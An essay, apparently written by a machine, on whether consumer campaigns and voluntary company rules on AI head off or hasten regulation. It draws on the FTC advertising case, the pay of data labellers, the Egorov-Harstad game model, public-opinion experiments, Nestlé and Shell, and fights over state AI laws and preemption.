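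Law360's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is A Risk* (2026), a column by two antitrust lawyers, explains the FTC's case. The six agencies control more than $81 billion in American advertising. Before 2018 they competed over how well they kept clients' advertisements away from bad content. The FTC alleges that they then agreed on a common minimum standard, which at first covered uncontroversial categories such as piracy and spam and by 2022 included "misinformation". Some of those involved wrote that agencies should "speak as a single entity". On this argument, a publisher that the agencies wrongly excluded would have had few other buyers for its advertising space, and readers would have lost news that the advertising paid for.

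NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, argues that the Omnicom condition effectively forbids Omnicom to use NewsGuard's ratings and punishes NewsGuard for its journalism. In its complaint, published in FIRE's *NewsGuard v. FTC* (2026), it calls this a violation of free speech. The FTC also demanded NewsGuard's internal records but withdrew the demand in April 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. A lower court refused to block the FTC, and a federal appeals court heard NewsGuard's challenge in October. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025) reported that the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected to the order because it inserts the government into decisions about which outlets should receive advertising.

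The FTC has a reasonable case against a secret agreement among six companies that dominate a market. Brazil's antitrust agency made a similar charge against the soy traders. But the FTC's orders also stop an advertising agency from relying on another organisation's list of publishers to avoid, if the list is based on political views or journalistic standards, even when no competitor uses it. It is hard to see why protecting competition requires that.

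None of the orders forbids a brand to leave X on its own for any reason, including Grok, and pictures of undressed children are not a political viewpoint. But the agencies can no longer agree on a common standard for when AI makes a platform unfit for advertising. An agency that draws up a list of publishers for one client to avoid on political grounds is also barred from offering that list to other clients. Each brand therefore has to decide for itself, and X will notice which ones leave. Brands that wanted to press a model provider together could face similar limits, so it might be safer for each to sign its own contract, as the tomato buyers did.

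### The people who label the data

Workers who prepare data for AI are the closest match to the sewing workers of the 1990s. Data labellers write sample answers, rate a model's replies and mark violent or sexual text to train filters to recognise it. Content moderators review users' posts and remove the worst. AI and social media companies often hire both through outsourcing firms in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines.

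In January 2023 TIME magazine reported that Sama, an outsourcing firm, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, so a worker earning $2 got 16 percent of that. The contracts were worth about $200,000, so doubling the workers' pay would have cost OpenAI very little. Workers told the magazine that the material had caused them lasting distress. Sama had already ended the work early, and it announced that month that it would leave content moderation.

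Former Facebook moderators in Kenya sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, and in September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court ruled that the case against Meta could go ahead. Moderators from several countries formed a union alliance in Nairobi in April 2025. Most of the pressure has come from courts and unions. No consumer brand appears to have dropped an AI provider over these workers' conditions or publicly demanded better ones.

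One reason is the long supply chain. A shopper who uses the furniture chain's chatbot deals with the chain, which pays a chatbot company, which rents a model from a provider. The provider hired an outsourcing firm, which hired the labeller. Anti-sweatshop activists could hold up a shirt with a brand's label and name the factory that sewed it, but nobody can trace a chatbot's answer to the person whose ratings shaped it, and confidentiality agreements discourage that person from speaking.

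Campaigners could do without the furniture chain and target OpenAI directly, since ChatGPT is a famous consumer product and people know who makes it. But ChatGPT kept gaining users after TIME's report named OpenAI, and the people who deleted the app in 2026 were angry about the Pentagon rather than about what TIME had reported.

A retailer could still put its existing supplier code into its AI contracts and ask which firms label the AI provider's data and what they pay their workers. Nike published a list of its factories, but no large model provider is known to publish a list of its labelling firms.

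## Do voluntary brand rules hold back the law or bring it closer?

A company that limits its own use of AI may hope to prevent a stricter law. If that works, campaigners who win a promise from the company may not get the law they would have preferred. But a campaign can also draw legislators' attention to a problem they had ignored.

### A company, a regulator and a boycott

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a game between a company, a regulator and a group of activists. The company can change a harmful practice voluntarily, the regulator can impose the change by law, and the activists can boycott the company. Each can act at any moment, and the game ends when the practice changes.

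The company and the regulator would both prefer the company to change voluntarily, because a law would require the regulator to pay inspectors and the company to fill in forms. But the company would most like to change nothing, which is the worst outcome for the regulator.

The first case has a company and a regulator but no activists. If the regulator knew that the company would change tomorrow, it would wait and avoid the trouble of making a law. But if the company knew that the regulator would wait, it would never change. In the only stable outcome, therefore, each acts at a random moment, at a rate that makes acting and waiting equally good for the other. The randomness can represent what each side does not know about the other's plans, even though companies do not really choose at random.

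The rates depend on five quantities:

- s is the yearly benefit to the regulator when the practice changes.
- q is the regulator's extra yearly cost if it has to impose the change by law.
- c is the company's yearly cost of the changed practice.
- k is the company's extra yearly cost if the change comes by law.
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit is worth if it comes a year later. (In Baron and Diermeier's model, r was the reward.)

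The company changes at a rate of r(s − q)/q a year, and the regulator acts at a rate of rc/k. If r is 0.1, s is 10, q is 2, c is 3 and k is 1, the company's rate is 0.1 × 8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 and the regulator's is 0.1 × 3 ÷ 1 = 0.3. The combined rate is 0.7 a year, so the first change by either takes about 1.4 years on average. The company moves first 57 percent of the time (0.4 ÷ 0.7).

At these rates, each side does equally well by acting now or waiting. A regulator that acts now gets 10 − 2 = 8 a year. If it waits for the company to act, it gets the full 10, but later, and at a rate of 0.4 the delay lowers the value of waiting to 8 a year. The company pays 3 a year if it changes now. If it waits, it risks a law that would cost it 4 a year, but the law may be delayed, which lowers the expected cost to 3 a year.

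| Case | Company's rate | Regulator's rate | Company moves first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2, k = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% | 1.4 years |
| q = 5, k = 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 2.5 years |
| q = 2, k = 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 2 years |

In the middle row, enforcing a law costs the regulator more, yet law becomes the more likely outcome, coming first 75 percent of the time. Egorov and Harstad call this result perverse. The higher cost makes the regulator willing to tolerate a slower company, so the company delays. The regulator does not slow down, because its rate depends only on the company's costs. In the bottom row, the law burdens the company more, so a smaller risk of it is enough to keep the company willing to change, and voluntary change comes first more often.

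When a regulator is present, the chance to change voluntarily helps the company and hurts the activists. If the company could not make a believable promise, the regulator would act at once, the company would pay 4 a year, and the activists would get what they wanted. Because the company can make such a promise, the regulator waits, and the activists lose an eighth of the value of an immediate change in the top row and a fifth in the middle row.

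Without a regulator, only a boycott can make the company change. The boycott costs both sides money every year, and each hopes that the other will give up first. The company may change to end a boycott or to prevent one, if a lasting boycott would cost it more than the change. Activists who care more about the issue are less likely to win in this version. They will carry on even when the company is slow to yield, so the company can hold out for longer. Egorov and Harstad mention that Rainforest Action Network was almost ready to give up on Citigroup when dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, damaged the bank's reputation.

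A boycott threat is also weaker than it looks. In the outcome that Egorov and Harstad focus on, activists never start a boycott if doing so takes any money or effort, and the company never changes because it knows this. The threat works only if the activists gain something from the launch itself, such as publicity or new members.

When all three players are present, a boycott speeds up the regulator and leaves the company's pace the same, so the activists boycott to bring on the law. If running the boycott costs the activists a quarter of what the change would be worth to them each year, then with the numbers in the top row, the company's rate stays at 0.4 while the regulator's rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The company's rate stays constant only because the regulator in the model does not mind boycotts. If the regulator disliked them, the company would change faster during one.

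The model assumes that a voluntary change is permanent and as good for the public as a law, and much of the evidence from real companies contradicts both assumptions. Instacart ended its price tests but kept its discount tests, and the soy traders left their pact after almost 20 years. The model also includes only one company, so it cannot show what happens when one brand changes and its competitors do not.

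### Do company promises make people want a law less?

The regulator in the model weighs costs and benefits, but real legislators also listen to voters and campaigners. If a company's promise persuades these people that a law is unnecessary, it can reduce the pressure to pass one as well as improve the company's reputation.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported a strict environmental rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In some versions every company in the industry had joined the programme, and in others only half had. Its requirements were either demanding, such as 70 percent recycled content in packaging, or modest, such as 30 percent.

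One group was 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation organisation. The table shows how much their support for the strict rule changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Companies taking part | Demanding programme | Modest programme |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 |
| Half | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |

A modest programme that everyone joined reduced support for regulation several times more than a demanding one that half the industry joined. More than 1,700 people who had signed a climate change petition responded in much the same way. In simulated political contests described by Malhotra (2019), the side that wanted regulation won 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing, 16 percent when the whole industry adopted a modest programme, and 4 percent when it adopted a demanding one. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

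Later research makes the danger look much smaller. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments on real companies and real bills, with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. (ESG, for environmental, social and governance, is a common label for companies' voluntary efforts.) In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before all of them gave their views on a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges made no measurable difference to support for the bill. They made the company seem more moral and credible, but did not make it more persuasive when it took a side on the bill.

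The second experiment used a topic on which opinions would be easy to move: neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, about which few people have firm views. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit them, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. These participants thought the problem was already being solved, which lowered their support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose one, which raised it.

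Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test, in which a whole industry joins a voluntary effort. They found no effect in the full sample, but support for regulation fell by less than two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two further experiments on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. A company's announcement can increase support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. People may take a promise as a sign that the problem is real and that companies can afford to fix it. California's egg laws fit this loosely. Voters passed the state's cage-free law in 2018, three years after McDonald's made its pledge, but they had already passed a law on hen cages in 2008, when hardly any company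 had made such a pledge.

The failed replication is good reason to doubt that brand promises weaken the general public's support for regulation. It is weaker evidence about activists and officials, because Kim and colleagues tested neither group, and activists' views shifted considerably in the original experiments. If an activist group accepts a company's promise and turns to another issue, legislators face less pressure, whatever the average voter thinks. Kim and colleagues also point out that their results don't show whether voluntary efforts make companies more convincing when they lobby regulators directly.

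Small effects can also matter if a vote is close. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) draws on a Swiss national referendum held in November 2020. A proposal to make Swiss companies answer for harm they caused abroad won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

### Nestlé and infant formula

In the 1970s critics accused Nestlé, the Swiss food company, of promoting powdered baby milk to mothers in poor countries. Many of these mothers had no clean water to mix it with, or diluted it too much to make it last. Mothers who started on free samples could lose their own milk by the time the samples ran out.

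In 1975 Nestlé and several other infant formula manufacturers set up a trade council with its own marketing code, which critics dismissed as weak. Activists in the United States formed the Infant Formula Action Coalition and began a boycott in 1977. In 1981 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted an international code against advertising formula to the public by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against.

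The industry's own code had therefore failed to prevent a stricter one. But the international code is only a recommendation, and each country has to write it into its own law to make it binding. Nestlé promised in 1984 to follow it, and the activists called off the boycott. They resumed it in 1988, accusing the company of supplying hospitals with free formula.

Egorov and Harstad cite the Nestlé boycott as one that produced no credible voluntary action and led governments to step in. Their example is India, which effectively banned Nestlé's promotion of formula and feeding bottles in 2003. The case partly supports them. Activists resumed the boycott in 1988, which suggests they did not find Nestlé's 1984 promise credible, though it was a real concession at the time. But India's ban came 26 years after the boycott began and tightened a 1992 law, so other factors must have contributed substantially.

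The Nestlé boycott also started in a country that never made the international code law. The United States government opposed the code, and the laws came in countries where more babies were at risk. A model with one regulator cannot represent a boycott in one country and laws in others, but this pattern may be common for companies that sell in many countries, including those that put chatbots in their products.

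Shell gave in much faster. In 1995 it planned to sink an old oil storage platform, the Brent Spar, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the platform, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and the company dropped the plan after two months. Egorov and Harstad count this as a campaign that succeeded without government intervention. But in its statement, Shell complained of hostile ministers and politicians, several of whom had called for boycotts, so the company may have feared governments as well as a loss of customers.

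Legislators sometimes act before campaigners do, and their laws can be easy to get around. In 2010 San Francisco's board of supervisors barred restaurants from giving away toys with unhealthy children's meals. McDonald's got around the ban by charging ten cents for the toy.

The toy and soy cases depart from Egorov and Harstad's model in different ways. In 2007 large toy companies asked Congress for a testing law, because a careless rival's scandal had reduced their own sales. The economists Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant have modelled a similar motive, in which a company that activists have already forced to change wants the law to force its competitors to change too. With chatbot toys, more than a thousand small sellers had no way to make one promise that would bind them all, and two states soon banned the toys. The regulator in Egorov and Harstad's model would also act at once against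 a company that could make no credible promise. The soy traders did make a credible promise, and nearly all the buyers joined, but Mato Grosso used its tax law against the pact. No player in the model would do that, because the regulator always gains when a company restrains itself.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The theories give different advice depending on whether a regulator is ready to act. In the United States in 2026, state legislatures were readier than Congress. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that only one of them, a weak measure on the electricity costs of AI, could plausibly pass before the November elections. Meanwhile, state legislatures were passing AI laws covering toys, prices and the most powerful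 models.

The model therefore predicts that campaigns on AI will mostly lead to state laws, and the case of AI toys fits. PIRG's tests and NBC's reporting led FoloToy and a few retailers to act, and legislators in California and New York went much further. Instacart fits less well, because it ended its price tests within days of learning that a federal agency was investigating, as a company trying to get ahead of a regulator would.

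Regulating AI is also expensive for a government, which has to hire people who understand the systems and keep checking software that changes with each update. In the model, this expense makes companies slower to change and leaves more for the law to do. A ban is cheaper to enforce than a safety standard, because an inspector only has to check whether the toy is on sale. This may be one reason two states chose bans, although legislators have other reasons to prefer a simple rule.

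If Malhotra and colleagues are right, a voluntary programme weakens support for a law only when nearly the whole industry joins. Consumer brands have no AI programme that broad. L'Oréal, Dove and Aerie each made their own promise about images, hiring software has no common rule, and advertisers are less free to agree on a common rule since the lawsuits over X. A single furniture chain that limits its chatbot is therefore unlikely to weaken support for a law.

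The companies that build AI have come closer to a shared programme. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, using what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. On average they earned only about half of the available points. Nearly all the important American developers had joined a programme that required fairly little, and many of them did not fully carry it out. This is close to the combination that Malhotra and colleagues found so effective at heading off regulation.

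Voluntary rules do not seem to have won over the public. In a June 2026 poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and standards led by government to standards led by companies by 62 percent to 24. The institute favours regulation, and the wording of such questions can affect the answers, but a survey firm with no such position found similar distrust in the same month. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about AI rules that the industry proposes. Of these, 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third weren't sure.

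People elsewhere mostly agree. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory schemes. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for offices, police forces or armies. But Brazilians leaned slightly toward letting technology companies regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

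None of these surveys began by describing what companies were already doing, so they cannot show that voluntary promises have no effect. They do show that most people still want a law despite the promises made so far.

### Lobbying by companies that also restrain themselves

A company that cannot persuade the public to oppose a law can still lobby legislators. Kim and colleagues note that Coca-Cola has supported bottle deposit laws in some places and opposed them in others while publicising its own pledges on plastic.

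AI developers have behaved similarly. In 2024 OpenAI, which already had a voluntary safety framework, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers liable for some catastrophic harms. It argued that the federal government should set such rules. Newsom, by then governor, vetoed the bill. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as the leading companies had already promised to do.

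In that case the voluntary rules seem to have both helped the law along and limited how much it required. Legislators could require the frameworks with little fear that companies would find them impossible, because the companies had written them. The law made the promise enforceable, which matters because companies had kept their promises to the White House unevenly. But it left each company to decide most of what goes into its framework.

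Consumer brands have also opposed AI rules. In 2025 the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade group, sued to block New York's law on personalised prices. A federal judge dismissed the suit that October, and the state's attorney general later questioned Instacart under the law.

The largest fight is over whether Congress should override state AI laws. American lawyers call this preemption too, but here it means one government's law displacing another's, and a company's voluntary rule may play no part in it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected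 that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wants a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the industry had lost fights over the issue in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was considering a federal minimum that states could exceed. Voters seem to side with the states. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress does, and 16 percent would bar them from doing so.

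A company could reasonably prefer one demanding federal law to fifty different state rules for the same chatbot. Fifty sets of rules would burden a small company more than a large one. The toy companies that wanted one national law in 2007 got a stricter one than most of them had asked for.

But an override without strong federal rules would stop the states, the most active regulators, from acting. In Egorov and Harstad's model, a company facing a regulator expects to pay the full cost of changing its practice, which is 3 a year in the example. If there is no regulator and activists would lose money by starting a boycott, the company pays nothing. That difference gives a company a clear reason to spend money on getting an override, though the model leaves out lobbying, which Egorov and Harstad suggest as a subject for later research. The company's voluntary rules would help it argue that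 state regulation is not needed, and once the states could no longer act, it would have less reason to keep those rules.
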